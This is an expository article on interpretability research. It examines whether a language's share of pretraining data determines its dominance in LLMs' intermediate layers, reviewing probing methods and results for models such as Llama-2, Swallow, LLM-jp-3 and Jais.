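# How a language's share of pretraining data relates to its dominance in a model's intermediate layers

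## The question and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and for most models, most of that text is English. The models can also read and write many other languages. When researchers look inside a model as it processes French or Chinese, they often find traces of English partway through the computation. The usual explanation is that most of the training text was English. If that is right, a model trained mostly on another language should show traces of that language instead, and the traces should get stronger or weaker as the language's share of the training text rises or falls.

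The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) describe each layer as computing a correction from the token's own vector and those of all earlier tokens, then adding it to the existing vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it has the same length at every layer. They studied Meta's Llama-2 models, the smallest of which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the largest 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

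The question is how a language's dominance in a model's intermediate layers depends on its pretraining share, the fraction of the model's pretraining tokens in that language. A language's dominance is how strongly a probe (a method for reading information out of hidden states) assigns that language to hidden states that come from text in other languages. The language a probe assigns to a hidden state is called its latent language. The training objective does not require hidden states in the intermediate layers, those between the first and the last, to resemble words in any particular language. Yet Wendler and colleagues found that the intermediate layers of Llama-2, whose training text is about 90% English, favor English words even when the model translates from French to Chinese.

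### Two claims about a shared space

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) stated the idea behind this question most explicitly in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They named it after a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates meaning from the separate senses. Their hypothesis contains two claims that are easy to confuse.

The first claim is that a model maps texts with the same meaning to similar hidden states, whatever language the texts are in. Absolute similarity is hard to interpret among vectors with thousands of dimensions, so Wu and colleagues state the claim as a comparison. Take an English sentence *a*, its Chinese translation *b* and an unrelated Chinese sentence *c*, and write M(x) for the hidden state that the model computes for x. Then

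sim(M(a), M(b)) > sim(M(a), M(c)),

where sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

The second claim applies to models with one dominant training language: the words of that language anchor the shared space. Suppose the model has just read the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to". The word it has to produce next is the Chinese for "write". According to the claim, the hidden state in the intermediate layers lies closer to the English word all the same:

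sim(M(prefix), emb("write")) > sim(M(prefix), emb(Chinese word for "write")).

Here emb(t) is token t's row in the unembedding matrix. The anchor language is the one whose words lie closest in this sense.

The first claim can be true of a model even if the second is not. Wu and colleagues tested the first on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences with four models. In all four, translations resembled each other more than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. One of the four was BLOOM, a multilingual model with a fairly balanced training mix, in which they found no clear latent language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a more direct test. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and measured how evenly the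 internal features in each layer responded to the different languages. The measure rose toward the middle layers, peaked in layers 5 and 6 and then fell, as it did in models dominated by English.

So a shared space can form without a dominant language. Pretraining share becomes relevant with the second claim because it may explain which language dominates the space and how strongly.

### Three shapes for the curve

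Dominance might depend on the share in at least three ways. Under the proportional hypothesis, it rises steadily with the share. Under the threshold hypothesis, it stays low until a language passes some share, then jumps. Under the relatedness hypothesis, the dominant language is whichever well-resourced language is closest to the language of the text, whether or not it has the largest share. The relatedness hypothesis comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), who concluded in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* that models with two strong languages favor the one more similar to the source and target of a translation. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) likewise reports that Aya-23, a multilingual model, activates representations of related languages when it translates.

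To illustrate the predictions, suppose five models differ only in their mix of English and Japanese, with English making up 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pretraining data. Each also gets a trace of French and Chinese, too little to change these percentages. Researchers feed each model French text and Chinese text and record the average probability that a probe assigns to English. French serves as the relative of English, and Chinese stands in for a relative of Japanese because the two share many written characters, although they belong to different language families.

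| Hypothesis | Text | 10% English | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | either | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Threshold (at 60%) | either | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Relatedness | French | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Relatedness | Chinese | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Only the shapes of the curves matter. The proportional curve is a slope that need not follow the diagonal exactly, as long as equal increases in share bring roughly equal increases in dominance. The threshold curve is a step, which could occur at any share. Relatedness produces two curves, one for each kind of text, which are flat and far apart as long as both languages have enough data. The example assumes that 10% is not enough, so at either end the larger language dominates because the other has too little data.

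All four rows agree at 10% and at 90%, so comparing only a mostly English model with a mostly Japanese one would show the latent language switching from English to Japanese, but not which hypothesis was true. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires models with intermediate shares, tested on more than one kind of text. If the only test text were French, an effect of relatedness would look like a threshold somewhere between 10 and 30%.

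### Reading a language off a hidden state

No one can observe a latent language directly. Researchers infer it, and they have three main instruments for doing so.

The most common is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step too early. In the notation of Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, the formula is

p = softmax(W_U h).

A prompt might ask for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur" (flower). The researcher runs the model on this prompt up to some intermediate layer and takes h, the hidden state of the last token. Applying the model's usual final rescaling to h and multiplying by the unembedding matrix W_U gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all. The resulting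 distribution, p, is the prediction the model would make without the remaining layers.

These are probabilities of tokens, and the researcher needs probabilities of languages. Wendler and colleagues therefore chose prompts with one obvious answer and added up the probability of every token that could begin that answer in a given language:

s(ℓ) = Σ p(t), over all tokens t that can begin the answer in language ℓ.

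The sum for Chinese covers the character 花 and a token for the first byte of its computer encoding, which the model can use to spell the character out. The sum for English covers "f", "fl", "flow" and other openings of "flower", with and without a preceding space. Short openings can be ambiguous, since "fl" also begins the French "fleur". Wendler and colleagues discarded words whose translation shared an opening token with the English, but Bayazit and colleagues did not discard words for that reason alone. Zhong and colleagues avoid part of the problem by scoring the whole word. They feed in its tokens one at a time, read each token's probability at the same layer, and multiply the probabilities.

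The scores s(ℓ) don't necessarily add up to 1, because most tokens in the vocabulary don't begin the answer in any language. To get a distribution over languages, Bayazit and colleagues divide each score by the total for all candidate languages. Suppose English and Chinese are the only candidates, and the tokens that begin the answer have a total probability of 0.09 in English and 0.01 in Chinese. English then scores 0.9, even though 90% of the probability is on tokens that begin neither answer. For ordinary text, which has no single right answer, Wu and colleagues use a large web corpus to estimate how strongly each token indicates each language, and weight those estimates by p.

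The softmax can turn an even change in the logits into something close to a step, which affects how the three curves should be read. With two candidate languages and one opening token each, the normalized score for English is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the English logit minus the other logit. If g rises in equal increments from −4 to 4 over the five invented models, the score runs 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98. A steep curve from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence for a threshold in the model itself. Some studies count only which language ranks first in each prompt, which can sharpen the step further.

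The logit lens may also misread earlier layers, because training fits the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of the last layer, and earlier layers may encode the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens systematically favors some vocabulary items over others and works badly on certain models. With BLOOM, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. This weakens the evidence above from Wu and colleagues, who used the logit lens on BLOOM and found no clear latent language, mostly seeing symbols without clear meaning. BLOOM may have no anchor language, or the logit lens may not work on it.

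The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as the remedy, inserts a trained correction before the output step:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b).

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train only these, so that the corrected reading at each layer matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The corrected readings are smoother and predict the output much better, but the training can also hide which language the intermediate layers favor. If a hidden state leans toward "flower" and the model goes on to write 花, the correction is trained to turn "flower" into 花. Wendler and colleagues did not use the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. Finding little English with a tuned lens is therefore poor evidence that the intermediate layers contain little English.

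The Gaussian-mixture probe does not use the vocabulary. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, ran the same 100 sentences in each of nine languages through a model and collected the hidden states at every layer. They reduced the vectors to fewer dimensions, keeping 98% of the variance, and fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each language's hidden states at each layer. For a new hidden state, the probe calculates how likely each distribution is to produce it and converts these likelihoods into language probabilities, with no language favored in advance. The dominance of English over French is the average probability assigned to English across the tokens of French text, and the overall dominance of English is the average of that figure over all the other languages. The distributions may reflect script or tokenization as much as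 language. Also, because French has its own distribution, English can score highly on French text only where the two distributions overlap. A hidden state can lie well inside the French distribution and still decode to an English word, and Bayazit and colleagues found that the probes often disagree about the same hidden states.

Studies define "dominance" differently. Bayazit and colleagues use it for the highest probability that any language receives, including the language of the prompt. If a probe confidently labels French text as French, the text scores high on their measure but shows no dominance in Shani and Basirat's sense. Bayazit and colleagues' pivot rate is closer to that sense, since it is the fraction of prompts for which the leading language is not the one the task calls for.

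### What counts as a share

Using share as the horizontal axis also has a problem, because a small share of a huge corpus can be a lot of text. Wendler and colleagues put Chinese at 0.13% of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens, or 2.6 billion tokens. A small experimental model trained on 5.2 billion tokens, half of them Chinese, would have the same amount of Chinese training data. If dominance depends on how well a model has learned a language, the number of tokens may matter more than the share, and the two models belong at the same point on the axis. They belong far apart if dominance depends on competition between languages for the same hidden states.

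Training in stages adds a second ambiguity. Swallow is a Japanese model made by continued pretraining, which means training the finished Llama-2 further on a new mix of data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, lists Swallow as 90% Japanese and 10% English. Those figures describe only the 100 billion tokens of the second stage. Llama-2 had already been trained on 2,000 billion tokens, of which 0.10% were Japanese and 89.70% English. Over both stages, Swallow's training data is about 4% Japanese and 86% English. Whether Swallow is better described as a Japanese or an English model depends on how much of the first stage's effect survives the second, which is partly what the experiments are meant to find out.

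A language's share can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in documents, tokens or disk size. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) describes the published shares for Llama 2 and the older GPT-3 as document-level figures, so the calculations above, which treat them as token shares, are approximate. In *DCAD-2000* (2025), a dataset covering more than 2,000 languages, the amount of text in Cyrillic script is 20% of the amount in Latin script by documents, 29% by tokens and 44% by disk size. Filtering after the count can also change the shares. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, lists Russian at 13.26% of the documents in one of its source collections, but the developers kept only the best 10% or 33% of documents for Russian and 19 other large languages.

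Some text has no clear language. The published breakdown for Llama 2 labels 8.38% of the pretraining data "unknown", a category that *MEXA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, describes as partly programming code. The category also includes any document for which the language classifier was less than 50% confident. Excluding it from the total raises the English share from 89.7% to 97.9%, but excluding code is awkward because its keywords and comments are mostly English.

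Most developers don't publish the language shares of their pretraining data. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) tried to estimate the missing shares from the models' output. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences from an empty prompt and counted how often each language appeared. For the two Llama 2 models they checked, the rank correlations between the estimates and the published figures were 0.77 and 0.80. These correlations show that the estimates put the languages in roughly the right order, but they don't show whether the percentages are accurate, which matters for testing the proportional hypothesis.

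### What comparisons can and cannot settle

Even if the shares were known exactly, comparing finished models could mislead, because models from different developers differ in much more than their language mix. LLM-jp was trained on equal parts of English and Japanese, but it also differs from Llama-2 in training size and vocabulary. According to the 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues, it was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2,000 billion for Llama-2, and its vocabulary has 96,867 tokens, compared with 32,000. Vocabulary is a serious alternative explanation for a correlation between share and dominance. Wendler and colleagues noticed that the detour through English seemed weaker where a language had single tokens for its words, and developers who add Japanese text tend to add Japanese tokens as well. English is also the largest language in most of these models, so comparing them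 cannot separate the effect of being the largest language from anything peculiar to English.

A correlation can still show whether there is a pattern to explain. A clear exception, such as a heavily English model with no English dominance on a probe known to work for it, would count against any simple version of the proportional or threshold hypothesis. The absence of a correlation is weaker evidence when there are few models and their language shares are uncertain.

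To attribute a change in dominance to a language's share, researchers have to vary the share while keeping the architecture, tokenizer, number of training tokens and sources of text the same. The resulting curve is a dose-response relationship, the only kind of evidence that can distinguish between the rows of the table. Such runs are expensive, which keeps them small, and a curve from a small model may not hold for a large one. Keeping the total fixed also doesn't separate the effect of a language's share from the effect of its token count. When English rises from 50% to 70% of 100 billion tokens, the model is trained on 20 billion more tokens of English and 20 billion fewer of the other language. Separating these effects requires a second series of runs with a different total.

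## Models whose language shares are published

The claim that a language dominates a model's intermediate layers because it makes up most of the training text began with research on Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues found English words in the model's intermediate layers and could compare this finding with its published language mix, which had more than 500 times as much English as German and almost 700 times as much English as Chinese.

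A few models trained on far less English than Llama-2 also have published language shares, and Zhong and colleagues later ran a version of the same experiment on them. Their results, together with those for Llama-2, allow a first, rough test of the proportional hypothesis.

### The detour through English

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt listed four words with their translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate. The repetition task had the same layout, but the model only had to copy the last word. In the cloze task, the model read two solved examples, then had to supply the word missing from a short description.

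The researchers searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, so that the probability of a language is just the probability of one token. They found 139. After translating the list and removing ambiguous words, they had 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

They applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt at every layer, then compared the probability of the correct answer with that of its English equivalent. When the answer was Chinese, neither version had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English version rose sharply and then declined. The probability of the Chinese answer grew slowly, overtook that of the English one and rose sharply in the last five layers. The translation and cloze tasks both showed this pattern at all three model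 sizes.

For the largest model, translating into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues divide the computation into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the logit lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to a random guess. One to two bits corresponds to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens. In the second phase, then, the lens already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and its prediction is in English.

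Token energy measures how much of a hidden state has any bearing on the next token. Write u_t for token t's row in the unembedding matrix. The energy E of a hidden state h is then

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t ÷ average of cos²(u_t, u_s) over all pairs of tokens t and s.

A hidden state has an energy of 100% when it is as close to the tokens as they are to one another. At 20%, its average squared cosine with the tokens is only 4% of the average among the tokens themselves. Most of such a hidden state lies in directions that the logit lens cannot decode, though later layers may still use them.

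Because of this low energy, Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers operate in an abstract "concept space", rather than concluding that the model translates its input into English and works on the translation. A hidden state in this space represents a concept, such as sweetness, together with information about the context and the language of the answer. It lies closer to the words for that concept than to other words, and closer to the English word for it than to the Chinese one. They attribute this bias toward English to the amount of English in the training data.

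Their experiment did not test that attribution, because the three sizes of Llama-2 share one language mix and so provide only one value of language share. Mistral-7B, from another developer, behaved the same way, but the researchers give no language mix for it.

In the repetition task, English rose first when the model copied German, French or Russian words, but Chinese rose alongside English or faster when it copied Chinese words. Llama-2's training data contained slightly less Chinese than German, so the amount of data does not explain this difference. The vocabulary might, since all the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements on versions of Llama-2 with a different language mix and on models with less English-centered vocabularies.

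### Ordinary text and a Chinese-dominant model

Word lists are unusual input, and a prompt that asks for a translation might itself encourage a detour through another language. Wu and colleagues instead used Wikipedia text and compared models with different dominant languages. They classified Llama-2 and Llama-3 as English-dominant, Baichuan-2 as Chinese-dominant, and BLOOM as multilingual with no dominant language. Their main results come from versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and models with 70 billion showed very similar trends.

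In one test, Llama-3 read 1,000 passages of Chinese, each cut off partway through. At each layer, the researchers compared the probability of the Chinese token that came next with that of the first token of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English token was substantially more probable than the Chinese one, and it stayed ahead until layer 31. The model therefore favors English in these layers even when it is only continuing a Chinese text.

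The other test covered all four models and 10,000 English and Chinese sentences. Wu and colleagues scored each language over the whole vocabulary. They started by assuming that all languages are equally common, so the probe gave English no advantage for being common in the training data.

When the Llama models processed Chinese, English dominated the intermediate layers and Chinese only the final ones. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern, with intermediate layers closer to Chinese when it processed English. No language clearly dominated in BLOOM, although the logit lens works badly on that model.

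The reversal in Baichuan-2 is strong evidence against the idea that English always becomes the anchor language, whether because of its grammar, its script or its place on the web. It is much weaker evidence about how dominance changes with language share, because Baichuan-2's developers have not published its shares. Wu and colleagues call the model Chinese-dominant, while Zhong and colleagues group it with models trained on a balanced mix. If its data was 80% Chinese, the reversal would fit both the proportional and the threshold hypothesis. If Chinese had only a narrow lead over English, a small difference in share would be enough to determine which language dominates.

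### Nine models and their shares

Zhong and colleagues compared Llama-2 with eight models whose developers wanted better performance in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. For each language, they chose one model made by continuing to pretrain an English-centric model and one trained from scratch on a mix of that language and English. They call the models trained from scratch balanced models. The table gives the language shares they list. A model's "own language" is the one its developers specialized it for, and Llama-2's figure is its share of Japanese.

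| Model | Training | English | Own language | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | from scratch | 89.7% | 0.1% (Japanese) | 10.2% |
| Swallow | continued from Llama-2 | 10% | 90% Japanese | 0% |
| LLM-jp-3 | from scratch | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese | 7.4% |
| ChineseLLaMA2 | continued from Llama-2 | 0% | 100% Chinese | 0% |
| Baichuan2 | from scratch | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Claire | continued from Mistral | 0% | 100% French | 0% |
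| Lucie | from scratch | 33.3% | 32.1% French | 34.6% |
| SambaLingo-Arabic | continued from Llama-2 | 25% | 75% Arabic | 0% |
| Jais | from scratch | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic | 11.6% |

The row for LLM-jp-3 adds up to 101.8% because of an error in its last column. The National Institute of Informatics' model card, *llm-jp-3-13b*, lists the number of tokens from each source. The sources add up to 1,007.2 billion tokens of Japanese, 950.2 billion of English, 114.1 billion of programming code and 1.1 billion of Chinese and Korean, which is 48.6% Japanese, 45.8% English and 5.6% everything else. The row's Japanese and English shares are therefore correct.

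Jais is less balanced than its category suggests, because it was trained on twice as much English as Arabic. According to Inception and Cerebras Systems' *Jais Family Model Card*, the training data for the version that Zhong and colleagues tested contained 283 billion tokens of English, 141 billion of Arabic and 56 billion of code, so the "other" column is all code. The developers also produced some of the Arabic by machine-translating English books and Wikipedia articles. That text counts toward the Arabic share, but its content and perhaps some of its phrasing come from English.

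In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) report that they chose to train Lucie on at least as much French as English, with the rest of the data in Spanish, German, Italian and code. English is one of the two largest languages but makes up only a third of the data.

Like Swallow's row, the table's other rows for continued pretraining cover only the last stage of training. Gouvert and colleagues explain that Claire's developers trained an existing model further on French dialogue, mostly transcripts of conversations and plays. Taking the table at face value would therefore wrongly put Claire at the far end of the axis, with no English. Claire was built on Mistral, and nobody outside the company that made Mistral can say how much English the model has seen.

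### Filling in the blank

Zhong and colleagues took their test words from a database that compares Japanese and Chinese vocabulary. They selected 166 pairs of words with the same meaning but different characters, so that a Japanese answer could not be mistaken for a Chinese one. GPT-4 translated the words into the other languages, and the researchers corrected mistakes in the English and French. GPT-4 also wrote a description of each word in each language. For "music", it described the missing word as the art of sound that one can listen to.

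Each model then did the cloze task in its own language, with two solved examples in the prompt. The researchers recorded the probability of the correct answer and of its English equivalent at every layer. The whole prompt was in the model's own language, so any English in the intermediate layers had to come from the model itself.

Llama-2 relied on English in its intermediate layers in every language tested, as Wendler and colleagues had found. The models with continued pretraining showed their own language in the early layers, but most still relied mainly on English. The balanced models relied mainly on their own language from the early layers onward, with very little English.

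Lucie was the one exception Zhong and colleagues named among the balanced models. It sometimes gave the English answer a higher probability than the French one. They suspect the word list caused this. They had made sure that the English and French answers differed, but some of the English answers are also French words with a similar meaning. If the French answer were "métier" and the English one "occupation", for example, a model that gave a high probability to the French word "occupation" would score as English. The exception is therefore weak evidence for or against English dominance in Lucie, since the test cannot separate the two languages cleanly.

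The researchers could not check GPT-4's Arabic translations or confirm that they used the usual words, and they suggest this as one reason the Arabic answers had low probabilities. Wrong or unusual words would make Arabic look weaker than it is, so they could hide a preference for Arabic but would be unlikely to create one.

A model could give a Japanese answer to a Japanese prompt because Japanese dominates the model, or because neither language dominates and the model uses the language of the prompt. Another experiment by Zhong and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations. They wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what its highest mountain is called. They asked each model about the United States and Japan by name and recorded the answers. Then they replaced the country's name with "our country" and tracked the probabilities of both answers through the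 layers.

When the question was in Japanese, Llama-2 favored the American answer in most of the middle layers, while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 favored the Japanese answer from an earlier layer onward. When the question was in English, all three favored the American answer. LLM-jp-3 favored the answer that matched the question's language in both cases, which suggests that neither language dominates in that model. The evidence is indirect because the two answers differ in country as well as language, so a model might associate English questions with America without representing anything in English.

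### What "90% Japanese" means for Swallow

Swallow's mixed result has to be read against its approximate shares over both stages of training, 2,000 billion tokens for Llama-2 and 100 billion for the continued pretraining:

Japanese: (2,000 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.90) ÷ 2,100 = 92 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 4.4%

English: (2,000 × 0.897 + 100 × 0.10) ÷ 2,100 = 1,804 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 85.9%.

Japanese makes up about 4% of Swallow's cumulative training data, so both the proportional and the threshold hypothesis predict that English will be the stronger of its two latent languages, as it is. If Swallow were a 90% Japanese model, English's lead would be a serious counterexample to both. The amount of Japanese in its intermediate layers is more surprising. In *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a noticeable probability of Japanese in those layers during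 the Japanese cloze task, whereas Llama-2 used English. Yet English's cumulative share was less than four percentage points lower in Swallow than in Llama-2.

One possible reason is that later training counts for more than earlier training. The calculation puts a rough limit on how much more. Suppose dominance follows the share, but each token from the second stage counts w times as much as one from the first. Japanese would draw level with English when

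2 + 90w = 1,794 + 10w,

which gives w ≈ 22. English is still ahead in Swallow, so under this assumption a late token counts for less than 22 early ones. That is a loose limit, and it leaves room for a strong effect of recency.

Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) explain in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* that they included the 10% of English text to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average score on English tests fell from 54.0 to 49.2, while the Japanese average rose from 39.6 to 46.3. The model kept much of Llama-2's ability in English, so it would be odd if its hidden states no longer leaned towards English.

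The larger vocabulary may be another reason for the extra Japanese. Fujii and colleagues added 11,176 Japanese words and word fragments to Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. Without them, the model has to encode many characters as three byte tokens each, so a two-character word can take six tokens. Because Zhong and colleagues multiply the token probabilities, a word of six tokens with a probability of 0.7 each would score 0.12, while the same word as a single token with that probability would score 0.7. Adding tokens can thus raise the measured probability of Japanese even if the hidden states have not moved meaningfully closer to Japanese.

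Swallow therefore differs from Llama-2 in its cumulative share of Japanese, the order of its training data and its vocabulary. The cloze task cannot show which of these differences made Japanese visible, so the comparison is not good evidence about the effect of share. The same problem affects the other models with continued pretraining.

### Testing the proportional hypothesis

Language shares are known for Llama-2 and three balanced models, LLM-jp-3, Lucie and Jais. The cloze task compares only English and one other language in each model, so the relevant figure is English text as a fraction of the text in those two languages. This fraction is 99.9% for Llama-2 when the other language is Japanese, 66.7% for Jais, 50.9% for Lucie and 48.5% for LLM-jp-3. The simplest form of the proportional hypothesis predicts that the English answer will receive about the same fraction of the two answers'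 combined probability.

LLM-jp-3 clearly departs from this prediction, since English should receive about half of the probability but receives very little. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that English was nearly absent from the intermediate layers of an earlier version, LLM-jp v2.0, on the Japanese cloze task. The LLM-jp project describes that version's corpus as about 130 billion tokens of Japanese, 120 billion of English and 10 billion of code.

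The comparison between the two versions also bears on whether a language's share or its number of tokens matters. The LLM-jp-3 corpus had almost eight times as much Japanese and English text as the v2.0 corpus, in nearly the same proportions, and both versions used Japanese for Japanese prompts. The 130 billion Japanese tokens in the v2.0 corpus were apparently enough for this to happen alongside a similar amount of English. The comparison does not show what would happen with much less Japanese, or with the same amount of Japanese and far more English.

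Jais is the more demanding test because its pretraining data contains twice as much English as Arabic. If the larger share determined the latent language, English should lead even when the prompt is in Arabic. But Zhong and colleagues report that the balanced models rely mainly on their own language, and they name only Lucie as an outlier, so in Jais the language of the prompt seems to prevail over the language with the larger share. They also report that, unlike Llama-2, the specialized models did not begin with the American answer to questions about "our country" when asked in their own language. The low probabilities of the Arabic answers make the size of any Arabic lead uncertain, and a single model with partly unchecked test words is weak evidence.

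The simplest proportional hypothesis leaves out the effect of the prompt. After a model has read several sentences of Japanese, a Japanese continuation is more likely than an English one for reasons unrelated to which language anchors the shared space. The results could be explained by a threshold, with English dominating above some share between 59% and about 86% (the cumulative figure for Swallow). They could also be explained by a smooth effect of share if the prompt's language has a fixed advantage.

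A small invented model illustrates this. Suppose that the logit of the English answer minus the logit of the own-language answer is

g = ln(English share ÷ own-language share) − 2.5,

where ln is the natural logarithm and 2.5 is the fixed advantage of the prompt's language. Converting g into a probability, as in the two-language case of the logit lens, gives the following scores for English:

| Model | English ÷ own language | g | English score |
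|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Japanese | 897 | 4.3 | 0.99 |
| Swallow, both stages | 19.6 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Jais | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| Lucie | 1.04 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| LLM-jp-3 | 0.94 | −2.6 | 0.07 |

These scores match the reported pattern, in which English dominates in Llama-2, English leads a mixture in Swallow, and the model's own language mostly dominates in the balanced models. The match is not evidence that the formula is right, because the value 2.5 was chosen to produce it and Swallow's position doesn't account for the order of training or the new vocabulary. The match does show that the results don't require a threshold. Dominance could change gradually with the ratio of the two languages and still look like a switch, because the sample has no models between Jais and Swallow.

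Two shares change between Llama-2 and the balanced models. The share of English falls from 90% to between 33% and 59%, while the share of the language each balanced model targets rises from a fraction of a percent to between 29% and 49%. English may lose its dominance because there is less of it, or because a model trained on enough Japanese stops relying on English for Japanese, however much English it was also trained on. Jais is slight evidence for the second explanation, because English is still its largest language. Separating the two would take models in which one share changes while the other stays fixed, with code or a third language making up the difference.

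More recent models show the same general trend. Bayazit and colleagues found that English competes more strongly with the target language in Llama-2 than in Aya-23 or Apertus, both of which perform better across languages. They also found that the plain logit lens assigns more probability to English than other probes do on the same hidden states. This bias toward English makes the scarcity of English in LLM-jp-3 more convincing and its strength in Llama-2 less certain.

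Zhong and colleagues tested only the 6.7-billion-parameter Jais model, but comparing others in the family could sharpen these results without new training. The five smallest Jais models, from 590 million to 13 billion parameters, were all trained on the same 480 billion tokens, so differences among them would show the effect of size at a fixed share. One of the 30-billion-parameter models was trained on 1,500 billion tokens in nearly the same proportions. If the cloze results changed little with size among the smaller models but shifted sharply in the larger one, the number of tokens would be a likely cause.

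## Comparisons across a dozen models and across training checkpoints

Zhong and colleagues compared only four models with known language shares, using only the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues tested more models with more probes and followed two of them through training. Their results broadly support a link between English-heavy training and English in the intermediate layers. But one probe detects hardly any English in OLMo-2 when the model processes other languages, even though it was trained almost entirely on English text.

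### Twelve models and three probes

Six of the 12 models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and EuroLLM-9B. The other six are Aya-23-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-2-7B, two sizes of the older GPT-2, and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-Nemo. Instruction tuning is a shorter training stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow requests.

The tests with known answers used 414 copying prompts and 414 cloze prompts in six languages, and 16,146 translation prompts into nine target languages. Bayazit and colleagues scored each language on these tests by the tokens that could begin the answer, as Wendler and colleagues had. Their main translation results leave out prompts that translate from or into English.

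The other tests used ordinary text, which consisted of sentences in up to 27 languages and 882 questions in ten languages from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. Ordinary text has no single right continuation, so the researchers took hidden states from the middle of each prompt and used both the logit lens and the tuned lens to generate short continuations directly from an intermediate layer. A separate program identified the language of each continuation. The researchers also applied the Gaussian-mixture probe to the same hidden states.

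The researchers summarize each probe's results with the pivot rate and the highest probability for any language. They call the second measure dominance, but "confidence" is a clearer name, because it is high whenever the probe gives one language a high probability, whichever language that is. Suppose the probe assigns a French prompt probabilities of 0.6 for French and 0.4 for English. The confidence is 0.6 and there is no pivot. If the two probabilities are swapped, the confidence is still 0.6, but the prompt counts as a pivot to English. Only pivots to English show English dominance in the sense used so far.

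### English in Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus

The tests with known answers showed the clearest pattern. In Llama-2, English words often kept a fairly high probability through the layers, even in translation between two other languages, such as Finnish to Turkish. English was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, where words in the target language became probable in earlier layers and led more consistently.

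The results also depended on the task. When a model only had to copy a word, the word's language peaked sharply in the late layers. The cloze task produced lower peaks and more competing languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya-23. Copying is easier because the word is already in the prompt, so a strong result for the prompt's language on that task is weak evidence about which language dominates the shared space.

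### How much depends on the probe

The plain logit lens gave English much more probability on ordinary text than in the tests with known answers. Those tests count only tokens that can begin a correct answer, whereas a free continuation can contain any English. The tuned lens moved probability toward the prompt's language, but its training pushes it in that direction anyway.

The Gaussian-mixture probe also assigned less probability to English and more to the prompt's language than the logit lens did. The two methods differed most for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, particularly between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. A researcher using the logit lens on those layers would report strong English, while one using the probe would report from the same hidden states that the prompt's language was ahead.

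No independent measurement can show which result is right, and both can be, since the probes measure different things. Each probe may therefore have its own curve relating English dominance to English share, and points from different probes don't belong on the same graph.

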